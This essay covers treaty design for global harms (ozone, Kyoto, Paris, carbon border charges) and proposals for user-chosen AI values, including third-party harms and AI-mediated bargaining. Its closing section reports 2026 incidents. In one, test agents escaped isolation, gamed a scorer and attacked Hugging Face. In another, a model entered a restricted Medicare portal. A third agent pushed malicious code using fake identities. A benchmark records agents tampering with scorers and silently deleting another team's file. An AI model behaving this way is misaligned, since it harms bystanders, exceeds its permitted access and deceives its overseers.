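Members have also cheated, or failed to stop their firms from cheating. In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Other scientists used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half or more of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

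The members caught and stopped this violation, but it took them about six years, and they caught it partly because stations happened to be downwind. In November 2026 they discussed building stations in regions that have few, but couldn't agree. Scientists were also detecting more of the gas HFC-23 in the air than countries reported. The members responded by encouraging countries to share measurements voluntarily and asking for more research.

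At the same meeting they agreed on 695 million dollars for the fund in 2027–2029, nearly half of it carried over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat considers this adequate. The treaty's technical panel had estimated that the fund would need 1.28 to 1.75 billion dollars, according to Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil’s HVACR sector* (2026). If the panel is right, poorer countries may miss later targets that they accepted on the understanding that others would pay.

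### Kyoto, Paris and the freedom to leave

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels from 2008 to 2012. Poorer countries had no limits. A country that missed its limit was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30 percent, in the next period. But it could avoid the penalty by not accepting a limit for that period, or by leaving. The United States never ratified the treaty. Canada's emissions were far above its limit when it announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. Its environment minister said staying would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars.

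Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, found that all 36 countries that stayed in the protocol met their obligations, nine by buying credits for reductions made elsewhere. This is weaker evidence for the treaty than it sounds, because much of the total reduction came from the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc, most of which happened before the Kyoto conference.

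Governments could have copied the ozone treaty's trade limits in a climate treaty, but the threat to enforce them would have been hard to believe. Few products contained CFCs, whereas almost everything takes fossil energy to make or move, so refusing goods made with it would have stopped most world trade. Members of the UN climate convention also never agreed on how to vote, so they take major decisions by consensus, which is close to unanimity, and a country that expects to be penalised has a strong reason to object.

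Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target, and the committee that reviews compliance has no power to punish. Nearly every country joined, which is an achievement, but countries readily agree to a treaty that requires so little of them.

Countries can also withdraw with few consequences. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021, and left again on 27 January 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that the US exit from the wider UN climate convention is due in 2027. The federal government sent no delegation to the UN climate conference in Turkey in November 2026.

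The United States emits about 13 percent of the world's fossil carbon dioxide, which corresponds to 13 of the 100 jurisdictions in the earlier example. If all 100 were making the cut and those 13 stopped, the gain to each of the other 87 would fall from 40.2 to 33.7. They would still be much better off than if everyone had stopped. But each would be paying 9.8 while the 13 received the same benefits without paying, and its government might find it hard to persuade voters to continue.

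So far, other countries have mostly carried on despite the American withdrawal from the treaty. Sadasivam (2025) describes the rest of the world, led by China, racing to build renewable energy while the United States turned away. This is reassuring about the effects of the withdrawal, but it is weak evidence that the treaty works, since solar panels that are worth buying for the electricity alone would probably sell without it.

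The world will emit 38.2 billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide in 2026, 0.4 percent less than in 2025, according to Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Part of the fall is due to solar and wind power, and part to the conflict in Iran, which disrupted oil use. The researchers don't expect the decline to last unless clean energy grows faster. Total emissions, which include those from deforestation and other land-use changes, will rise slightly to 43.3 billion tonnes.

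Nobody knows what emissions would have been without the agreements. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, compared with 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Cheaper technology explains some of that improvement, and the agreement may explain some too. The ozone treaty also limits warming, because CFCs trap heat as well as destroying ozone. IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, quotes estimates that the treaty's original measures will prevent up to 1°C of warming by 2050, so the ozone treaty may have done more to limit warming than the climate treaties have.

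### A club with a tariff at the door

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposes a way to give climate agreements the penalty they lack. A group of countries would agree on a minimum price for emitting carbon dioxide and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. Non-members would still benefit from a more stable climate, but they would have worse access to the members' markets. That access is a club good, which countries would get by cutting a global public bad. As in Barrett and Dannenberg's trade game, staying out costs more with each country that joins, because more of an outsider's exports then face the tariff.

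Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no stable club did more than the regions would have done separately, which agrees with Barrett's pessimistic results on self-enforcing treaties. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few percent was enough to bring in all or nearly all the regions. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff left most of the possible gains unrealised, because cutting carbon cost more than the penalty.

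This last result is a serious limitation. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about 190 dollars of damage. If that is even roughly right, small tariffs can support only a fraction of the cuts worth making. Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders wouldn't retaliate, and retaliation would make the tipping point harder to reach.

### Europe's charge on imported carbon

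The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is the closest thing to such a tariff. European factories have to buy permits for their emissions, although the EU still gives heavy industry many of them free. The mechanism puts a charge on the emissions from making imported goods, to stop firms from avoiding the permit cost by producing elsewhere. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023 importers only had to report emissions, but they owe the charge on goods imported since January 2026.

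The charge starts small because the EU is withdrawing the free permits gradually. In 2026 an importer may subtract 97.5 percent of a benchmark from the steel's emissions. The benchmark is roughly what an efficient factory would emit. If a tonne of steel causes 2 tonnes of emissions and the benchmark is 1.4, the importer owes for 2 − 0.975 × 1.4, or about 0.64 tonnes. At a permit price of 75 euros, the charge is about 48 euros. By 2034 the subtraction will be gone, and the charge on the same steel would be 150 euros at that price.

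Importers can deduct from the European charge any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. This gives a foreign government a reason to impose its own price, since it then collects money that would otherwise go to Europe. Brazil passed a law to set up a carbon market in 2024, and Turkey did the same in 2025. China extended its market from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium. Turkish officials clearly had the European charge in mind, as the EU is Turkey's biggest customer. China had planned its expansion long before, so the charge doesn't fully explain it.

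It is too early to measure any effect on emissions, because importers don't have to hand over certificates for 2026 until 2027. The effects forecast so far are small. The Asian Development Bank's *Asian Economic Integration Report 2024* estimated that, compared with European carbon pricing alone, the charge would reduce world emissions by less than 0.2 percent and Asia's exports to the EU by about 1.1 percent.

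The effect is small because Europe's charge applies only to the carbon in a few kinds of goods that cross its border. A country pays no charge on the coal it burns to light its own homes. For this reason Nordhaus preferred a tariff on all imports, but that would be much harder to defend under world trade rules. Even Europe's narrower charge has led Russia to open a dispute at the World Trade Organization, and India strongly objects to it. The ozone treaty had a fund as well as a penalty, but Europe is charging poorer exporters without a comparable offer to pay for cleaner factories, so they understandably see the charge as a tax imposed by foreigners.

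### Ostrom's case for many separate efforts

Elinor Ostrom thought people were putting too much faith in a single global agreement. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), she argued that cities, regions, firms and countries could all act at once, under their own rules. She called this approach polycentric, meaning that many centres make decisions independently but take account of one another.

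Ostrom's first reason is that cutting emissions also brings local benefits. A city that replaces its diesel buses gets cleaner air, and a family that insulates its house has lower bills, so each has some reason to act even if no one else does. People in small groups can also see whether others are doing their part, which builds trust. And if a hundred governments try different policies, each can copy what works for the others. Ostrom acknowledged problems with this approach, including firms that move to places with laxer rules and people who claim credit for cuts they haven't made.

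Early national restrictions on ozone-depleting CFCs made the Montreal Protocol easier to agree on, but they didn't make it unnecessary. In the late 1970s, the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted CFCs in spray cans without a treaty, and showed that people were content with other kinds of deodorant. World CFC consumption fell for a few years, then rose until the Protocol as demand grew for refrigeration, foam and solvents.

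In climate policy, one group that lowers the price of a less harmful alternative may do more good than a treaty that many parties sign reluctantly. Germany paid generously for solar power in the 2000s, Chinese firms built enormous factories to supply the panels, and prices fell by about 90 percent in the decade after 2010. No treaty obliged either country to do this. German electricity customers paid a great deal for it, but the cheaper panels are now available to everyone.

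The United States had no official delegation at COP31 in Turkey, but Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, found governors, members of Congress and former officials filling the venues and promising that the country would return to the Paris Agreement. Their presence shows that some states can remain committed to an agreement after the national government leaves it. But governors can't bind the country, and a state that limits emissions from its power stations may import more electricity from its neighbours.

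Fossil emissions are still close to their highest recorded level after years of separate efforts to cut them. Ostrom could fairly answer that the global agreement hasn't brought them down either, and that emissions would be higher without the separate efforts. Her argument is a good reason not to wait for everyone, but it doesn't explain how separate efforts would get people to give up something that is still cheap and useful, such as a coal-fired steelworks that is already paid for.

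### What a partial agreement needs

Neither the ozone treaty nor the Paris Agreement suggests that controlling a global harm requires everyone's consent at the start. The ozone treaty began with a minority of countries and changed what the others stood to gain or lose, but the Paris Agreement had almost everyone's consent and did little to change those incentives. Some conditions made the ozone treaty's approach easier than it would be for carbon.

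| Condition | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | A small number of chemical companies | Almost every firm and household |
| Visible violations | Monitors can detect a banned gas in the air | Emissions are fairly easy to estimate, but countries choose their own limits |
| Cheap substitutes | Available soon after the treaty for most uses | Available for electricity and cars, still expensive for much steel, cement and flying |
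| Time to learn | Members tightened the limits repeatedly | Governments can adjust, but carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries |

Cheap substitutes probably matter most, because they reduce the penalty or payment that an agreement needs. They can also be created on purpose, as happened with solar power. Having few producers helps too, partly because they are easier to watch and partly because they can be bought out or offered a new product to sell. Visibility helps only if people have agreed on what counts as a violation.

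Both harms also depend on total emissions, so the ozone layer could survive about six years of illegal CFC-11. A partial agreement would protect far less against a weakest-link risk, where everyone's safety depends on the least careful party, and some risks from AI may be of that kind.

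## Proposals to let people choose their own AI, and the limits they set

Many developers and researchers want each user to decide, at least in part, which values their AI system follows. Users would avoid most of the obstacles that keep people in towns they dislike, because they can change AI providers without selling a house or leaving their relatives. This is probably the purest form of exit-based pluralism that anyone could put into practice soon.

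### The case for choice

If a whole country shared one chatbot, somebody would have to decide whether it swears, how it answers a teenager who asks about abortion, and whether it treats scripture as true. Any choice would leave millions of people with an assistant that offended them, much as 501 voters can shut the shops of the other 499. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) warn in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that a single standard would produce a "lowest common denominator" model that pleases no one despite trying to please everyone.

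If a country votes on the values of a single chatbot for everyone, there may be no clear winner. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, recall Condorcet's observation that majority preferences can form a cycle. Most people might prefer a frank chatbot to a neutral one, a neutral one to a pious one, and a pious one to a frank one. Whichever the country adopted, most people would prefer another. If each person picks their own, the country doesn't have to choose one.

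Choice also limits the power of AI developers. A developer whose assistant advised everyone could influence a whole country's opinions. Users who can leave restrain the developer, just as a few people on the verge of moving can restrain a government. Much of what people ask an AI to do, such as planning a meal or explaining a poem, affects hardly anyone else, so the case for letting people choose is as strong for those uses as it is for shop hours.

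### How competition could serve every user

Choosing between providers does little for a user if all of them are trying to manipulate her. A drug company's AI may recommend the company's own drugs even if its engineers understand what doctors want. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether competition can protect users from providers that don't share their aims. In the paper's model, each provider first commits to how its AI will converse. Each user then picks the provider that serves her best, talks to its AI and acts on what she learns. Providers care about what users do, and try to steer them through what the AI reveals or leaves out.

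The main result requires a condition called Weak Market Alignment, which has two parts. First, what a provider wants from one user must not depend on what other users do. Second, each user's interests must be roughly a weighted sum, with no negative weights, of some group of providers' interests in her decision, so no single provider has to share her aims.

Suppose a doctor is choosing between surgery, a drug and rest for a patient, and cares equally about results and savings. Surgery scores 10 for results and 0 for savings, the drug 7 and 7, and rest 0 and 10. The drug is best for her, with a total of 14, but she doesn't know the scores, while two AI providers do. One provider cares only about results and wants her to choose surgery. The other belongs to an insurer, cares only about savings and wants her to choose rest. If the first provider's advice leads her to choose surgery, the insurer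 can raise its score from 0 to 7 by telling her the truth, because she will switch to its AI and prescribe the drug. If she is choosing rest, the first provider has the same reason to be honest. Competition therefore leads her to the drug, even though it is neither provider's first choice.

The proof generalises this reasoning. If a user were doing worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model, any provider in the group could win her over by offering her that model. In equilibrium none of them wants to, so each must like her current decision at least as much as the one she would make with the aligned model. But her interests are a weighted sum of theirs, so she must also like her current decision at least as much, which contradicts the assumption. Every user therefore gets roughly the benefit of a perfectly aligned model.

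That model has only the information that every provider in the group has, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that users will benefit from data exclusive to one company. The guarantee is also weaker if the weighted sum matches the user's interests poorly. For instance, if every provider makes money by collecting personal data, no combination of their interests will include the user's wish for privacy, and competition may not protect it.

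Providers must also be able to treat users differently. If each provider has to offer everyone the same model, as when anyone can download it, a provider may hide information from all its users in order to hide it from a few. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which this leaves every user with almost nothing.

They tested their condition on survey answers from American demographic groups, using the groups to represent users and language models to represent providers. On average, a weighted mix of models matched the groups' answers better than the best single model did, and the match improved as they added models. Very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest political group to match. This is decent evidence that a varied market can cover varied opinions, but weak evidence about whether real companies compete as the theorem assumes, since the models in the test weren't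 competing for users.

### People who are not the user

In this model, a user's welfare depends only on her own action and the facts of her situation, so other users' actions can't hurt her. People who use no AI don't appear in the model. Even the patient in the example counts only to the extent that the doctor cares about him.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that serving one user's goals is too narrow an aim for an AI agent because it ignores harm to third parties, who neither chose the system nor use it. An agent running an online shop might set unfair prices or buy goods that cause severe environmental damage, and its owner might be happy with the profits. The law has long recognised that delegation increases such risks, since an owner with agents can do more business than one working alone. The threat of fines, prison and disgrace helps restrain human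 agents, but an AI agent has no built-in reason to fear them.

Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment. In direct alignment, an AI system pursues the goals of whoever operates it, whatever the effect on others. In social alignment, it pursues goals that take account of everyone it affects. In their example, a man's recommendation system keeps people on his social network but also polarises their politics. If this dismays him, direct alignment has failed. If he knows about it and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and social alignment has failed. Letting people choose their own AI could improve direct alignment for every user without improving social alignment.

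Social alignment allows some harm to others. For example, an AI that helps a firm design a better product hurts the firm's rivals, but most societies accept this because competition benefits customers.

A tool that suits each of its users can make all of them worse off. Suppose a town of 101 people has one clinic, and each person can use an AI agent that redials the clinic until it gets through. Using the agent makes a person 5 units better off, but it keeps the line busy, which makes each of the other 100 people 0.1 units worse off.

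| People using the agent | Result for each user | Result for each non-user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | −0.1 |
| 51 | 0 | −5.1 |
| 100 | −4.9 | −10 |
| 101 | −5 | – |

Using the agent leaves a person better off by 5, whatever the others do. If everyone uses it, each person ends at −5. Someone who objects and goes back to dialling by hand is still harmed by the other 100 agents jamming the line, and ends at −10.

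A harmless product would not solve the problem either. Suppose a rival agent calls once, leaves a number and harms nobody, and is worth 4.9 to its user. If all 101 people used it, each would get 4.9. But any of them could gain another 0.1 by switching to the agent that redials, so free choice would take everyone in the town from 4.9 to −5. Collina and colleagues' measure of welfare would not reflect the loss, because it would count the full 5 each person gets from her own decision.

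The size of the spillover matters. If each agent harmed every other person by only 0.01, universal use would leave everyone at 4, and the town could ignore the spillover, as Buchanan and Tullock would ignore the colour of a colleague's car.

### Where the proposals draw the line

Few advocates of choice want it to be unlimited. In its February 2023 statement *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, OpenAI proposed that AI should be "customizable by each user up to limits defined by society". OpenAI accepted that some users would get answers that others, including its own staff, strongly disagreed with. But it warned that extreme customization could help malicious users and produce flattering systems that amplify users' existing beliefs.

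The same year, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed a more detailed scheme with three tiers in *Personalisation within bounds*. The law sets restrictions that nobody can remove, then companies add their own restrictions and requirements, and users adjust whatever is left. Kirk and colleagues wanted bounds partly because some risks of personalization, such as political polarization and malicious use, fall on society and not just on the user.

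OpenAI and Anthropic now publish rules of this kind and revise them periodically. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules above the instructions of developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions above users'. One of its stated aims is to prevent serious harm to users or others, and no customer can override its ban on helping with biological weapons or mass surveillance.

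Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also has a short list of absolute prohibitions. For most other requests, Claude is meant to weigh how likely and severe a harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether they have consented. The constitution compares Claude to a builder who gives clients what they want but obeys the safety codes that protect other people. When Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

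Such rules work best when the harm is serious and evident from a single request. The clinic's jammed phone line is a harder case, because one call does almost no damage and the model making it may have no information about the hundred others calling. Instructing a model to account for how many people a harm affects is sensible, but it helps only if the model can get that information.

Leibo and colleagues think the right behaviour for an AI depends on where it is working, so swearing may be acceptable from an assistant for comedy writers but not from one for kindergarten teachers. In their scheme, the company that makes the underlying model is responsible for the basic safety, ethical and legal safeguards, and communities and app developers adapt the rest. A user could even have an assistant that uses racist slurs in private. But once the assistant deals with other people, the group's norms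 apply, whatever its owner prefers.

This is a sensible way to separate cases like shop hours from cases like the river, but private conversations can also have public effects. In Germany, hostile posts that people chose to read led to attacks on refugees who had never seen the posts. Leibo and colleagues worry that a companion chatbot that echoes its user's extremist jokes could help radicalise that user. They also ask whether a model's maker should stop an extremist network from instructing its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, and conclude that no single answer fits every case of this kind.

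Following Tiebout, they see some promise in letting people sort themselves among communities that each have their own AI. But they doubt that users would move freely, because leaving an online community can mean leaving one's friends. They also expect that some people, like the Sabbath-keeper, will be outraged that other people's apps exist.

### Who decides what the limits are

The phrase "limits defined by society" doesn't specify which society. The same chatbot may have users in San Francisco and Saudi Arabia, and may affect people in places where hardly anyone uses it. For now, companies set many of the limits, within the law.

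In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. He distinguishes a system's shareholders, such as its developers and the companies that run it, from its stakeholders, the people it affects. Where police use software trained on past arrests, the communities it affects most have the least power to correct it. He concludes that alignment requires continuing institutions where such people can contest decisions. In Hirschman's terms, they need voice because exit would not help them.

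Companies have experimented with letting the public help write the rules for a chatbot. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules, then trained a model on the results. This was a real attempt to share the decision, but people in other countries had no vote, and companies are free to ignore the results of such consultations.

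Competition can also undo a company's limits. If nine of ten providers refuse to let their agents redial the clinic, people who want a redialling agent will go to the tenth, just as the tannery can move upstream to a laxer town. People can also download some models and remove the safeguards themselves. Because users are free to leave a bad provider, they can also leave one whose rules protect other people. A limit on harm to third parties therefore has to bind every provider whose users could cause the harm. This usually requires a law when the harm stays within one country, and may require a treaty when it crosses borders.

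So people still need to agree, but on far fewer questions, and whether chatbots should swear isn't one of them. Some problems don't need a national rule. The clinic, for example, could clear its line by accepting only one call per patient each hour.

Korinek and Balwit explain how people can agree on limits without agreeing on values in general. Everyone might prefer A to both B and C but disagree about whether B is better than C. In that case, an AI system is socially aligned if it never picks B or C when A is available. They suggest nearly everyone would agree on basic safety measures to avoid human extinction, and on keeping people involved in the gravest decisions by autonomous weapons.

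They also observe that larger groups tend to agree on less. This is a problem for the worst spillovers, because a harm that reaches everyone needs a rule from the largest group, which has the most trouble agreeing on one.

Leibo and colleagues doubt that people agree even on preventing extinction. They argue that the dispute is about today's resources, which some people would rather spend on caring for the sick or on preventing dangerous concentrations of power. They are right that a shared wish to survive doesn't settle how much to spend on it or which research to stop. But almost every government joined the Paris Agreement without agreeing on who should cut emissions by how much, and people who disagree only about how much to spend on a precaution can compromise more easily than people who disagree about abortion. Limits on catastrophic harm may therefore be easier to negotiate than a complete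 set of values for everyone's AI.

### Paying for harm instead of forbidding it

A defender of choice can reply, as in the river case, that the people affected could strike a deal among themselves. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, those who cause a harm and those who suffer it will agree on whatever arrangement is worth most to them in total. His argument is usually stated with the added conditions that they know what is at stake and can enforce the deal. But Coase stressed that real bargaining is expensive, which is why people often rely on regulation.

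AI may make bargaining much easier. In his 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. If your child has asthma, your agent tells approaching delivery trucks that your street is expensive to enter. Each truck's agent then decides whether to pay you and your neighbours or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, everyone's agents lower their prices and clear the road.

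*The Coasean Singularity?* similarly forecasts that agents will dramatically reduce the cost of searching, negotiating and making deals in digital markets. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, also describes agents that faithfully represent people in negotiating and checking agreements.

The clinic example shows why cheaper bargaining matters. Suppose one patient's need is so urgent that redialling is worth 12 to her, while the other 100 people lose 10 in total. She should be allowed to redial, since she could pay each of them 0.1 and still gain 2. If each payment cost 0.05 to arrange, arranging them all would cost 5 and she would have to give up. If AI agents cut that to 0.001 per payment, the total would be only 0.1 and the deal would go through. A patient who gains only 5 from redialling would rightly not make the payments. A flat ban would stop her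 too, but it would also stop the first patient.

The best feature of Krier's proposal is that AI agents could make bargaining easier. This could also help victims who each lose too little to sue, such as Nozick's Americans who lose twenty cents apiece, because their agents could instantly join together and set a collective price. But a voluntary deal still needs the consent of the people it affects, so easier bargaining helps people reach agreement but does not replace it. Agents may also fail to find these deals. In the *Worse Together* experiments, separate agents often missed compromises even when they could message one another.

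Coase's conditions fail in several ways that faster negotiation may not fix. Rights may be unclear. Courts settled many questions about rights over land and noise long ago, but nobody has decided who has a right to a public debate free of machine-written messages. As on the river, who pays whom depends on who holds the right. If callers have a right to redial, the others have to pay them to stop. One caller's restraint is worth 10 to the other 100 people, and an ordinary caller would accept anything over 5, but each of the 100 can hope that the rest will pay. Payments might also attract people who had never planned to redial.

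The answer also determines who gets richer, and a poor patient with an urgent need may be unable to pay. Krier would use equal votes instead of payments for decisions about a community's basic values. That is a fair safeguard, but it requires people to agree on which decisions can be settled by payment.

Holdouts can also prevent a deal. If all 100 people must consent to the urgent patient's calls, two of them could demand 1.5 each, hoping to capture her gain. The total price would rise to 12.8, and she would give up. Krier discusses the same problem with homeowners who can block a new building. He proposes that they form a club in which each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept. The club makes the developer a single offer, and everyone receives the same price. He argues that exaggerating would be pointless, because it wouldn't increase anyone's payment and might prevent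 the deal.

That is true of an owner whose figure doesn't affect the price, but one owner's figure may set it. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 30, and the developer will pay up to 120 in total. The lowest common price that all three would accept is 30 each, or 90 in total. If the third owner claims to need 39, the total rises to 117, the deal still goes through, and she gains 9 by exaggerating.

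Economists have proved that this problem is general. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller keep their valuations secret and can't be sure that a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that if many people each have a veto, the chance of agreement can fall towards zero as the group grows. These proofs don't depend on negotiation being slow or expensive, so faster agents don't solve the problem. An agent that couldn't lie about its owner's lowest price might solve it, but few owners would choose such an agent to bargain for them.

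Krier's stronger remedies include taxing owners on the price they claim and requiring a coalition that blocks a project to compensate everyone who loses as a result. Either might work well, but a stubborn owner won't volunteer for them, so someone needs the power to impose them, and the community needs a way to decide who.

Some harms are also too large to compensate. Suppose one use of an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing 10 billion in damage. The expected cost is 10,000, and if a million users each paid that into a fund, it could cover one such accident. Ordinary insurance like this could work if someone can estimate the odds. But no fund can compensate the people killed by an engineered virus, and there may be nobody left to run the fund if enough people die.

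Finally, some victims can't take part because nobody knows who they are. A truck's agent can ask the residents of one street what they would accept, but someone about to release a self-copying program onto the internet would need a deal with everyone whose computer it might reach. People not yet born have no agents to negotiate for them.

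## Recorded harms to people who did not choose the AI system

In 2026, AI agents got into, or tried to get into, computer systems whose owners had no say in running the agents. The recorded damage was fairly small, but the owners could not have avoided it by choosing a different AI.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws in software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some agents joined the attack after noting in their reasoning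 that it was outside their assigned task.

METR based this account on six days at OpenAI's offices and over a thousand transcripts. It relied heavily on error-prone AI agents to read the transcripts, so the exact numbers may be off, but both companies confirm that the attack happened.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. The agents had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

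Hugging Face could not have protected itself by refusing to use OpenAI's products. Its customers could have stored their data elsewhere, but they would have had to guess which companies the agents would not attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also reached a customer of Modal Labs and a user's account on a third service. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began.

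OpenAI responded by isolating its tests more strictly, limiting internet access and adding monitoring. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. No court has yet ruled on his claims.

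Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that an OpenAI spokesman replied that the lawsuit singles out one company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair objection to suing only OpenAI, but it does not reassure bystanders if every lab has the same problem.

Bonta argues in part that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights a community shares. Lawyers have long made the same claim against people who pollute rivers. He wants a court to order changes in how the company works and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of two defendants. Counting each of the 80 incidents once against each defendant would bring the total to only $400,000, but counting every user OpenAI had misled could bring it to billions. The penalties would go to the state, so Hugging Face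 and any customers who suffered losses would probably have to sue separately for compensation. The court order is the part most likely to protect other outsiders.

### A government portal in Australia

On 18 June, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. While working on a health research task, it opened both public and non-public data, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). On 10 September, 84 days later, OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

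Medicare covers nearly everyone who lives in Australia, so boycotting OpenAI would not have kept anyone's details out of Medicare's files. The government could have made the portal more secure, much as a household in the flood experiment could build its own dam. But for 84 days OpenAI did not warn the government to check for damage.

The remedy has been mostly political. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay. Three other government systems may have been compromised. The government may have caused some of the delay in telling the public, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra. In November the magazine's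 *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that Albanese considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

### A safety test that reached strangers

The third case began in July, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose job is to find such dangers, gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge and ran it 122 times. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the worst of these, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

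The maintainers could have avoided the agent's approach only by turning away contributions from strangers, which would defeat much of the purpose of an open project. AISI found no harm, but said that in several cases it was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert, worked with the project's hosting platform to remove what the agent had left behind, and contacted the people the agent had approached.

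AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. In some runs, an error had also made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The test is therefore weak evidence about how often a model on sale would behave this way. AISI was at first unsure whether the agent had thought the exercise was fictional. AISI later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. In October, AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the attack rate did not fall.

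Anthropic has reported four more incidents in which Claude models reached the real internet during cybersecurity tests. The models had instructions describing a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured.

The agents in these incidents were working for a developer or an evaluator. No customer's choice of values caused any of the incidents, so limits on how far users can customize their AI would not have prevented them.

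### Other people's choice of model

In the AISI test, agents took unauthorised actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and used instructions that an earlier agent had left. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, compares models more systematically. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

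| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. It gives an example that harmed a third party. An agent told to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

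Suppose ten teams share that storage and each gives its agent 100 tasks like Gray Swan's. If nine teams use GPT-6.2 Astra and one uses Gemini 3.8 Flash, the nine teams' agents can be expected to cheat about 7 times in total and the tenth team's agent about 63 times. A team already using the model that cheats least can do almost nothing more to protect itself, except persuade the tenth team to switch.

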